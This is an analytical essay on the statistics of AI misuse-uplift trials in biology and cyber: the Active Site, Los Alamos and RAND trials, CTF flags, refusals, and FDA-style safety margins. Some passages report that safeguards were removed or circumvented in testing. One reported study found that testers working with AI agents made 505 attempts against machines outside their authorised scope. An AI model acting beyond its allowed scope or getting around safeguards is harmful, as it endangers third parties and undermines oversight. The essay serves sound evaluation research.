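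Five people in the control group completed all three tasks. If success at each task had been unconnected to success at the others, the group's success rates on the individual tasks would imply a completion rate of only 1.2%, or about one person. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, partly because some were more able and partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

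This overlap also explains how the AI arm could do better at two of the core tasks and still finish behind on the primary endpoint. Five of the nine people in the control arm who succeeded at virus production completed the whole set, compared with four of the 14 in the AI arm. With numbers this small, chance could easily account for the difference, so the control arm's lead is not good evidence that AI hindered people.

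Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the primary result before it was known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because experts forget how hard the work is for a beginner. However, the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

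After learning the result, forecasters expected the AI arm's success rate to reach only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that the trial's models made, including some in cloning, the one task where the AI arm did worse.

Because completion rates were low, the trial lost most of its statistical power. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the rise they expected. At the control arm's actual completion rate of 6.6%, they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). With five completions in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed about 13 for a significant result.

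A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would need roughly 350 people in each arm. That would be a large undertaking, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, according to METR, which evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. The researchers suggest running larger pilot studies to get the expected success rates right, or giving participants more time to finish.

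### The later Bayesian estimate

After seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks together. The model treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so what happened in cell culture informs the estimate for cloning. It also allows for some participants being more skilled than others. It produced two estimates that are easy to confuse with the primary result:

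| What the estimate describes | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core tasks, from the counts alone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the core tasks, from the Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Success at a typical task of this kind, from the Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence. In the first row, it belongs to a confidence interval for the registered primary endpoint. In the last row, it belongs to a credible interval for a hypothetical single task that was not part of the trial. This credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. Anyone who quotes 2.62 as the largest plausible uplift has to specify which interval they mean.

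People have already mixed up the estimates. Active Site's own summary gives completion rates of 5% and 7%, then an uplift range of "0.69x and 2.4x", without explaining that the range comes from the later model and not from those rates. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes the 1.4-fold improvement as a gain in step-by-step advancement, but the figure refers to success at a whole task.

The estimate for the core tasks rises from 0.79 to 1.32 because the statistical model gives less weight to the nine completions and more to the separate tasks, where the AI arm usually did better. This weighting is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different kinds of laboratory work, but the participants' transcripts suggest that its help was uneven. The AI models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for cloning.

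The researchers also chose this statistical model from four after the results were in, by testing which predicted the data best. All four gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. The 1.42 estimate is probably a better summary than 0.79 of how much the AI models helped on average, since it draws on far more successes. It should still be tested in another trial, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

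### Credit for partial progress

The primary endpoint treats a person who completed two core tasks the same as a person who never started. To measure partial progress, the researchers had registered a milestone for each task, and they later divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI arm was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning. Using a Bayesian analysis of how far each person got, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

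These measures use much more of the data than nine completions do, and they help show where people got stuck. But 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so an arm that happens to start well will tend to lead at many later steps. Some early steps also required little skill, such as reporting that one had started, or requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones.

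The score also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. In the AI arm, 13.0% reached the registered milestone for virus production, compared with 13.2% in the control arm. The list of steps replaces that milestone with an easier one, which has a cut-off of 5% of cells instead of 25%. With the registered cut-off, the AI arm would have led at 20 of 22 steps. Active Site's summary divides the work into different steps and reports a lead at 16 of 17. The AI arm led at most steps under each definition, but the differences show how much freedom researchers have when they define partial progress.

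How assessors code a step can change the explanation for failure. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the step of the cloning task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI arm as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 33 used the right combination in their last attempt, and 29 of those also chose a workable method. Twelve people succeeded.

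Under the original coding, 12 of 56 people (21%) completed the bench work that followed, which suggests that most lacked the manual skill. Under the new coding, the figure could be as high as 12 of 29 (41%), which would make bad advice a much larger part of the explanation. The new coding is debatable, because it would count a person who used the right pieces at first and then switched as having chosen wrongly. The counts also cover only the AI arm, so they can't show whether its members chose the wrong pieces more or less often than people without AI.

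The completion rates deserve priority among the trial's many results because the researchers named them as the primary endpoint in advance. Selective quoting is still easy, since a developer could cite the completion rates as proof that its models are harmless and a critic could cite the lead at 21 steps as proof that they are dangerous. The partial results give good reason to think that the models helped people to get started and to grow cells. They are much weaker evidence that more people would eventually have completed the core tasks, because the AI arm lost its lead in cloning at the last step.

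A future trial could register a single endpoint that includes partial progress. The win ratio would suit this, with participants compared first on whether they completed all the core tasks, then on how many they completed, and finally on the furthest step they reached. Blinded assessors would have to code the notebooks from both arms.

### Laboratory evidence from Los Alamos and the UK

The Los Alamos pilot shows how much a result can depend on the definition of success when a trial is very small. Ten employees of the national laboratory, none with experience of this kind of work, tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had the internet and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and each person could try twice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives enough detail to count successes in three ways:

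| Definition of success | Control arm | AI arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| An instrument detected the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, quotes only the first-attempt figures, which are the most favourable to AI. Even those figures could easily be due to chance. If four of the ten people would have succeeded at the first attempt with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI arm about 26% of the time.

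The first attempt may be the fairest comparison, because people who got stuck received advice from experts before trying again. Four of the five people in the control arm failed at the first attempt, compared with two in the AI arm, so the advice went mainly to the control arm. That would tend to hide any benefit from the model in later attempts. Two of the seven people who had passed every daily check also failed when the instrument tested their work. The daily checks relied mainly on whether the bacteria had grown, and bacteria can grow without making the protein.

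The pilot's researchers recommend dividing a task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. This would have helped Active Site's trial, where people who failed at cell culture never got to show whether they could produce a virus. The researchers also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, to leave room for AI to help. This is riskier, because such a task may be too hard even with AI. Active Site's tasks left plenty of room for improvement, but they were almost as hard for the AI arm as for the control arm, and the trial ended with too few successes to compare the two.

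The UK AI Security Institute reported more striking laboratory findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which brings together two years of tests of advanced models. According to Transformer, the institute used a real laboratory to test the ability behind its almost fivefold result for written virology instructions. Laboratory testing is better evidence that instructions are feasible than an expert reader's opinion. But the endpoint is still the quality of the instructions, so the result is compatible with the much smaller gains in Active Site's laboratory trial.

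Transformer also reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI. This finding is closer to Active Site's question because it concerns practical work. But it doesn't establish uplift by itself, because some novices succeed without AI. In Active Site's trial, five people completed all the core tasks using only the internet.

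## The RAND cyberattack trial

In the trial that UK AISI commissioned on lower-skilled attackers, RAND used hacking exercises. Success in such an exercise can be confirmed on the computer under attack, without the laboratory instruments and coded samples that Active Site needed to establish whether a participant had succeeded.

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND tested 157 people on challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains of differing difficulty, each a series of linked steps that amounts to a whole operation. Half the participants could use AI models from OpenAI (o3 and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The other half, the control arm, could not use AI tools.

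Four of the same researchers published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It adds that participants used the models as chatbots, had eight hours to work, and ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity.

### How a flag proves success

RAND used capture the flag (CTF) challenges, in which the organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, where a participant can read it only after breaking in. The participant submits the string, and a program checks it against the stored answer. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live contest, gives this clear test of success as a reason to use CTF challenges in research. RAND also divided its chains into questions, which shows how far participants got as well as whether they finished.

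Using a flag removes most of the problems of grading. False passes do the most harm when success is rare, but with a flag they are almost impossible unless someone cheats, since a person guessing ten random letters has about one chance in 140 trillion of being right. A success can still be missed if a participant breaks in but runs out of time before finding the flag. A correct flag also doesn't show whether the participant found it or got it from a friend, though researchers can catch this by giving everyone a different flag.

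Without flags, experts have to decide what counts. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its network and report the weaknesses. They matched 40 testers into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, a system that can carry out a long series of actions by itself. The researchers identified 128 distinct findings across the testers' reports and a separate run in which the agent worked alone. Two experts rated the severity of each finding, from 1 point for mere information to 8 for complete control of a machine. They agreed on 115 of the 128, with a kappa of 0.86, and a third expert helped settle the rest.

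The experts rated each distinct finding only once, however many testers had reported it. A finding therefore earned the same points in both arms, and polished writing could not raise its severity score. But someone still had to decide whether each tester had demonstrated the finding, and knowing the tester's arm could have influenced that decision. The scoring also oddly gives eight small pieces of information the same total as complete control of one machine.

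### What RAND found

| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher with AI | 5 points higher with AI |
| Completing the harder chains | almost nobody in either arm | almost nobody in either arm |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |

RAND says its estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. The differences in speed were not significant either.

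A trial of this size can easily miss a real gain as large as 18 points. Suppose each arm had 39 novices, and 30% completed the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 points worse to 39 points better.

The claim that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates. If the technical tier were the same size and its estimate as imprecise, the 13-point gap between the tiers would have an interval of about 30 points on either side. RAND accordingly calls the evidence for a larger gain among novices limited, and says it may reflect the "skill-levelling" found in other studies. Novices in the contest study wrote poorer prompts, which led to errors and failed tasks, and that is a reason to expect the opposite.

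The harder chains provide more information about absolute ability than about uplift. If nobody in an arm of 78 people completed a chain, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, but not much higher. This is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable inexperienced people to complete a difficult attack in eight hours. But success rates this low make it hard to compare the arms, which is the usual weakness of outcomes that require success on every component when one is very hard.

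For novices, the uplift was largest on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, as opposed to an "execution" boost across all tasks. The table illustrates both with an invented chain of four questions, showing the percentage of everyone in each arm who answers each question. In the control arm, 60% of those who reach a question answer it.

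| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 |
| AI raises success to 80% on the first question only | 80 | 48 | 29 | 17 |
| AI raises success to 80% on every question | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 |

Under onboarding, the gap starts at 20 points and shrinks to 4. With help on every question, it would grow to about 30 points before levelling off. RAND's pattern looks more like onboarding, but the choice of measure matters here too, because the risk ratio in the onboarding row stays at 1.33 throughout.

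Comparing only the participants who reached the later questions would be a misleading way to test for execution uplift. If AI helps weaker participants get that far, they will fail more often than the stronger ones who got there unaided, and the model will look less useful than it is.

### Why comparing finishers misleads

RAND's comparison of speed has the same flaw. Random assignment makes the two arms similar at the start, but AI may affect who finishes, so the people who finish in each arm may not be similar.

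In a hypothetical trial, each arm has 100 people with eight hours to complete a challenge. Both arms have 20 strong, 30 average and 50 weak participants, and AI never slows anyone down.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strong participants | finish in 3 hours | finish in 2 hours |
| 30 average participants | do not finish | finish in 6 hours |
| 50 weak participants | do not finish | do not finish |
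| Average time of those who finish | 3.0 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Average over all 100, counting 8 hours for the unfinished | 7.0 hours | 6.2 hours |

Among finishers, the AI arm looks almost one and a half times slower, even though AI helped everyone who finished with it. That arm's average includes 30 people who would not have finished without AI.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's speed, and in the control arm 20 people finish in two hours and another 20 in six, an average of four hours. In the AI arm, half of the slower group gives up after the chatbot refuses to help. The remaining finishers average 3.3 hours, so AI appears to make people 1.2 times faster, even though its only effect was to make some of them quit.

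Both mechanisms are plausible in RAND's trial. More novices completed the easiest chain with AI, and if the extra finishers were slow, the true time saving for capable novices could be greater than the reported 2.2-fold difference. Many participants also encountered refusals, which could have led slower participants to drop out. The figure is best treated as a description of the people who finished rather than an estimate of the model's effect.

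The method in the last row of the table preserves the benefit of randomisation because it counts every participant. Active Site used it, entering the full 53 days for anyone who never succeeded at cell culture. The result reflects both how fast participants worked and how many finished, so researchers should also report completion rates. They can also plot the share of each arm that has finished by each hour.

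*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's study of its Llama 3 model, used a version of such a plot. In the study, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems, had an hour on a CTF challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3. Each challenge had four phases. The plots show the share of started phases that people completed within a given number of minutes, so unfinished phases stay in the count. But people had to complete one phase to start the next, so the data on later phases still come from a selected group.

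With Llama 3, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed all four phases, with or without the model. Everyone worked without AI first, so any gain could have come from an hour's practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledged this, along with factors that could have reduced the measured gain, such as overrunning sessions that left some people short of time for meetings.

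They also warned that the study could detect only large effects. The main paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports more briefly that both groups "demonstrated insignificant uplift" over the internet alone. A reader could easily think this means Meta had shown the uplift to be negligible.

### Should the trial include the model's safeguards?

Half of the people in RAND's AI arm had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals slowed people down, so the trial measured the models and their safeguards together.

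Whether this is a defect depends on the estimand, the precise effect the trial is meant to estimate. Researchers running drug trials face a similar choice when side effects make patients stop taking the drug. They can estimate the effect of prescribing it, counting the patients who stop, or the effect it would have if everyone could tolerate it.

RAND had good reason to leave the safeguards on, since UK AISI's question was about attackers below expert level, and an unskilled attacker with a chatbot subscription would face the same safeguards. But if a trial with safeguards finds little uplift, a developer deciding how strong its safeguards need to be must know whether the model is weak or the refusals are working, because relaxing the safeguards would be safe only if the model is weak.

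The estimate without safeguards also suggests what attackers may soon have, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports UK AISI's finding that such models trail the leading closed ones by about four months on narrow cyber tasks and about seven on simulated networks. The lag was 6 to 10 months in 2025 tests, according to UK AISI, which cautions that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

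The "with safeguards" condition also varies with the model version and the account. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was preparing a cybersecurity study when an update made the model refuse more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers high-risk. A trial's result may therefore not apply to the next model, and a trial that uses ordinary accounts may overstate the help available to an attacker whom the company already suspects.

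Measuring the model's effect without safeguards requires a third arm with an unrestricted model. Researchers can't estimate that effect by excluding the participants who met refusals. Those people may have asked more advanced questions because they had got further, in which case excluding them would leave a weaker AI arm to compare with the full control arm. Splitting RAND's 157 participants across three arms would leave about 52 in each and make every confidence interval about 22% wider.

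Most of the biology trials removed or reduced the models' safeguards. Yu and colleagues achieved nearly the same by choosing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which supported authorised testing without frequent interruptions. If researchers studying misuse can run only one AI arm, an unrestricted model is the better default, because safeguards can fail and are easier to change than the model's ability. RAND's figures are closer to what people could do with the products on sale in late 2025.

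### What a flag leaves out

A flag proves that someone reached a particular place but doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed them on the way. The security company Irregular scores stealth separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks but only 52% of tests of evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%, so an evaluation that counted only successful attacks would have recorded progress without showing that stealth had hardly changed.

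Most exercises also have nobody defending the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes UK AISI as saying that its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building custom ranges because public capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. In a trial without defenders, a participant whose actions would set off alarms earns the same flag as one who leaves no trace.

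The outcome measure also leaves out damage. Yu and colleagues told their testers which machines they were allowed to attack, and used screen recordings and the agent's logs to count attempts against any others. The AI arm made 505 such attempts and the control arm made 8. Four people accounted for 87% of the AI arm's total, but 15 of the 20 testers with AI went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without. A criminal has no authorised scope, but stray actions can still break things the attacker didn't mean to touch and make the attack more likely to be discovered.

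The same study found large benefits that a single flag might also have missed. Testers with AI averaged 15.3 findings, compared with 5.6 for those without, and scored higher than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen testers with AI found a weakness on the internal network, compared with three in the control arm. The agent working alone made 22 findings but never reached the internal network, so its run would have counted as a failure if the only flag had been on an internal machine.

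Yu and colleagues recruited people with penetration-testing experience and gave them a newer model that could act on its own. Any one of these differences from RAND's trial could explain the gap in results, so the gains don't contradict RAND's finding.

Unintended shortcuts complicate adjudication. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. The institute had planted no route into the network, and success meant recovering one secret that gave control of its research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The range had automated protection but no people or AI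 systems responding to the attack.

A participant may reach the flag by a route the researchers didn't plan, such as a configuration error in the test network. Real networks have such errors too, and an attacker who exploits one has still got in. But if the AI arm finds the error more often, part of the measured uplift comes from a mistake in the exercise. Researchers can decide beforehand that any route to the flag counts, record the route each person took, and report the result with and without the successes that used the error. If they fix the error partway through the trial, they should fix it for both arms at once.

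A fixed target can also make attackers look less capable than they are. RAND's participants had to break into the systems they were given, whereas a real attacker who fails against one company can try another. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a February 2026 attack in which a low-skilled person used several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly used stolen passwords to get into devices that lacked basic protections.

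### AI agents on the same challenges

In June 2026, a month after RAND published the trial, Sperisen and colleagues reported that AI agents had solved all of the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

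This means nobody should use the trial's result as evidence about the tools available by the time it was published, though it may still be right about people with 2025 chatbots. Almost no one in the trial had completed the chains in eight hours, with or without AI, but they had since become cheap to complete. Paskov and colleagues quote a researcher who wants studies to separate how well people use AI today from how well they would use it after several more years. RAND's trial addressed only the first question, and its answer was soon out of date because the tools improved along with any skill in using them.

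Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference from such simple prompts, but the follow-up had no novices and no control arm, so it was not an uplift trial. The people who typed the prompts had spent months studying these attacks. A beginner might fail to install the program or not recognise a hung process.

If half of novices could complete a hard attack chain with an agent and 2% could without one, a trial with only 20 people in each arm would have about a 96% chance of getting a significant result. But it would mostly measure whether people can get the agent started, since the agent would do the hacking.

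In the follow-up, an agent used progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved it time and money. The researchers treat this as a warning about real networks that their owners have only partly repaired. It also means that at least one attempt did not start from scratch. A flag obtained that way looks the same as any other, so researchers have to check how each flag was obtained. To compare attempts, they also need to restore the target to its original state before each one.

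The follow-up also suggests that CTF challenges are close to their ceiling as a test of AI agents. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, partly because AI also helps defenders, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure. They expect such tests to be more complex and expensive, with results that depend on the defenders' skill. These tests would also reintroduce the judgement that flags were meant to remove, because someone would have to decide, for example, whether a defender who saw an alert and dismissed it had detected the attack. Researchers would also need to assign defenders to attackers at random. Otherwise, if the control arm faced better defenders, the difference in results could be mistaken for uplift.

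## How large a difference counts as meaningful assistance

A flag shows whether a participant broke in, but someone still has to decide how large a difference between the study arms should change what a developer does. That depends on whether the model made any difference, how large the difference was, and whether a difference of that size would lead to more harm. A significance test can answer only the first of these questions, but people often read its result as an answer to the other two.

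### Detectable differences and important ones

Clinical researchers use the term "minimal clinically important difference" for the smallest improvement that patients would notice and think worth a treatment's costs and side effects. Suppose patients rate their pain from 0 to 100, and relief of less than 10 points makes no difference to their lives. Two invented trials compare a painkiller with a placebo:

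| | People in each arm | Extra relief | 95% interval | Significant? | Large enough to matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 5,000 | 2 points | 1 to 3 | Yes | No |
| Drug B | 20 | 12 points | −4 to 28 | No | Quite possibly |

Concluding that drug A works and drug B doesn't would mislead patients about both. Drug B's estimated benefit is 12 points, which is as far from 24 as it is from zero, so the result fits a 24-point benefit as well as it fits no benefit. Similarly, "no significant uplift" doesn't mean that the gap between the arms is small.

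*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to set a threshold for practical importance before the analysis. It asks them to justify the threshold by the baseline in their field, the scale of use and how critical the task is, rather than by general labels such as "small" or "medium" effect.

Clinical researchers can ask patients how much relief they notice, but uplift researchers have no equivalent group to ask. How much a gain matters depends on how many people would attempt an attack and what else could stop them. Suppose 1% of attempts at some attack succeed, and a model raises that to 2%. If 200 people a year make an attempt, the model adds two successful attacks a year. If five people do, it adds one every 20 years. The uplift is the same in both cases, so researchers need an estimate of the threat as well as trial data to decide how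 large a difference is important.

### How drug regulators rule out harm

A small, inconclusive trial counts against a company that wants to prove its drug works. But when the question is whether the drug does harm, the usual significance test favors the company, because a small trial will probably find "no significant increase" even if the drug is dangerous. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document issued after the alarm over rosiglitazone, put the burden of proof back on the company. It asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of cardiovascular events lay entirely below a fixed limit.

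| Upper end of the interval | What the FDA recommended |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | More safety data before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval if the benefits justify it, then a further trial to get below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Usually no further cardiovascular trial |

A small trial has a wide confidence interval, so under this rule a company gains nothing by running one. The FDA also asked companies to include higher-risk patients so that there would be enough events to count. It asked them to plan their trials so that the results could be combined, and to have an independent, blinded committee adjudicate the events. It kept some room for judgement by warning that a risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit were below 1.8.

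Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should take a similar approach. Like OpenAI, they worry more about missing a dangerous model than about a false alarm. They want researchers to choose the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, researchers should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within bounds fixed in advance. Their example of a concerning effect is a fivefold improvement, which is far more permissive than the FDA's limits.

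The FDA has since dropped the two limits. Its *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the earlier guidance, reported that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of the events caused by blocked arteries, and that some had found a reduced risk. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, notes that such results led the FDA to approve two of the drugs for preventing cardiovascular deaths. The agency's advisers preferred to require later trials only when a drug showed signs of a specific risk.

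The FDA now recommends that testing of each drug include at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. It still wants cardiovascular events adjudicated. If a particular concern arises, a company may still have to collect enough events to "exclude a meaningful degree of risk".

This history is a reason to review margins as evidence accumulates, but a poor argument against having them. The FDA relaxed its rule after a decade of large trials had produced favorable results. Uplift researchers have no comparable record, and a reassuring trial of one model is weak evidence about a much stronger one released a year later.

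### What the laboratory trial could rule out

Active Site's trial would not have met the FDA's old standard. Its risk ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, with an upper limit of 2.62, well above the 1.8 that the standard allowed. The later Bayesian estimate for the same tasks has an upper limit of 2.35 and would also have failed. With five completions in the control arm, the trial would have met the standard only if two or fewer people in the AI arm had completed the tasks, a result that would have made the model look harmful to its users. The trial's actual result easily meets the fivefold limit.

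The number of people needed to clear a margin depends on the width of the confidence interval. Suppose a share p of people succeed in both arms, and each arm has n people. The logarithm of the observed risk ratio then has a standard error of about √(2(1 − p)/(np)). The upper confidence limit is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. To have a 90% chance of that limit falling below the margin M, researchers need room for another 1.28 standard errors. All 3.24 must fit between 0, the logarithm of a ratio of 1, and ln M. Solving for n gives:

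n = 2(1 − p)(1.96 + 1.28)² / (p(ln M)²)

With a margin of 1.8 and a success rate of 6%, close to the control arm's in Active Site's trial, the formula gives about 950 people per arm. About 57 people in each arm would succeed, compared with four and five in the trial's two arms. This calculation assumes that the model has no effect. If the model raised the success rate by 30%, researchers would need about 2,700 people per arm to show that the increase was less than 80%.

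If 60% of people succeed without the model, the formula gives only 41 participants per arm, but a 1.8-fold increase would require a 108% success rate, which is impossible. The smaller sample is therefore not a good reason to choose an easier task, since the trial would only rule out an effect that could not occur. Anthropic's fivefold trigger for Opus 4 had the same flaw.

### Ratios and percentage points

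Researchers can instead state the margin in percentage points, as in CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The CAP-IT researchers would accept the reduced treatment if they could rule out a difference of 8 points or more. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which borrows the method for testing AI software, reports that the observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the reduced treatment passed.

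To have a 90% chance of ruling out an effect of size d (0.15 for 15 points) when the model has no effect, a study needs about 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 1.28)²/d² people in each arm. The table gives this number for each effect size.

| Effect to rule out | If 6% succeed without AI | If 60% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio of 1.8 | 950 | 41, but the effect is impossible |
| Risk ratio of 1.3 | 4,780 | 200 |
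| 15 percentage points | 53 | 220 |
| 5 percentage points | 470 | 2,020 |

Rare success makes a ratio hard to pin down and a percentage-point difference easy. The choice of scale can therefore decide the verdict. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote for METR that knowing how novices perform without AI would make it easier to interpret a larger effect in a future trial, "say, 15 percentage points". He offered the number as an example, not as a threshold. But if it were the margin, the trial's own results would come out as follows, with the intervals in percentage points calculated from the published counts:

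| Outcome | Upper limit, risk ratio | Rules out 1.8? | Upper limit, percentage points | Rules out 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 2.62 | No | about 7 | Yes |
| Cell culture | 1.62 | Yes | about 28 | No |

The two scales lead to opposite conclusions for both outcomes. A developer free to choose the scale after seeing the data could declare either result safe.

A difference in percentage points is more closely tied to harm than a ratio is, because the number of extra successful attacks equals the number of attempts multiplied by the difference in success rates. But the relevant difference is the one in real attacks, where success is presumably much rarer than in a well-equipped laboratory with safe materials. A rise from 6% to 12% in the laboratory might correspond to a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in real attacks, which would preserve the ratio but shrink the difference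 from 6 points to 0.1. No trial can directly test whether the ratio carries over, so researchers should report both measures and state in advance which one their conclusion will rest on.

Another problem with ratios is that they become infinite when nobody in the control arm succeeds and someone in the AI arm does. Vaccaro and colleagues, who prefer ratios because they allow comparisons between different tasks, treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. That is reasonable if the task is impossible without AI. But if 2% of people can do it unaided, a control arm of 50 will still contain no successes about 36% of the time, and a single success in the AI arm would then trigger the warning.

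### How companies word their thresholds

Most published thresholds use an adjective to describe how much help is worrying. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covers models that "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, as Vaccaro and colleagues quote it. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done without the model. Amazon's framework refers to "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, objected that Amazon promised to measure uplift in controlled trials but never specified how much was material.

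Gupta and colleagues later set a numerical threshold for Amazon's tests. Their 527 usable attack-planning exercises covered all four kinds of weapon, and experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. To count as material uplift, a gain on at least one measure had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

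This is the clearest rule that any of these companies has published, and it led to action. But it can only detect uplift, not rule it out, so the three domains that did not meet it may still have had uplift above 10%. If the true gain on a measure were exactly 10% of the scale, the observed gain would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time, even before the significance tests. Requiring success in both comparisons makes the rule even harder to meet, although having many measures gives more chances to meet it. The correction also makes a missed danger more likely, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on strict corrections in safety studies.

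Gupta and colleagues also tried to connect the scores with harm. Experts estimated each plan's chance of success, and the researchers compared the averages with thresholds based on how often known past attempts had succeeded. The radiological plans exceeded these thresholds too. The estimates are opinions about plans that nobody carried out, but the thresholds are at least based on evidence from outside the trial.

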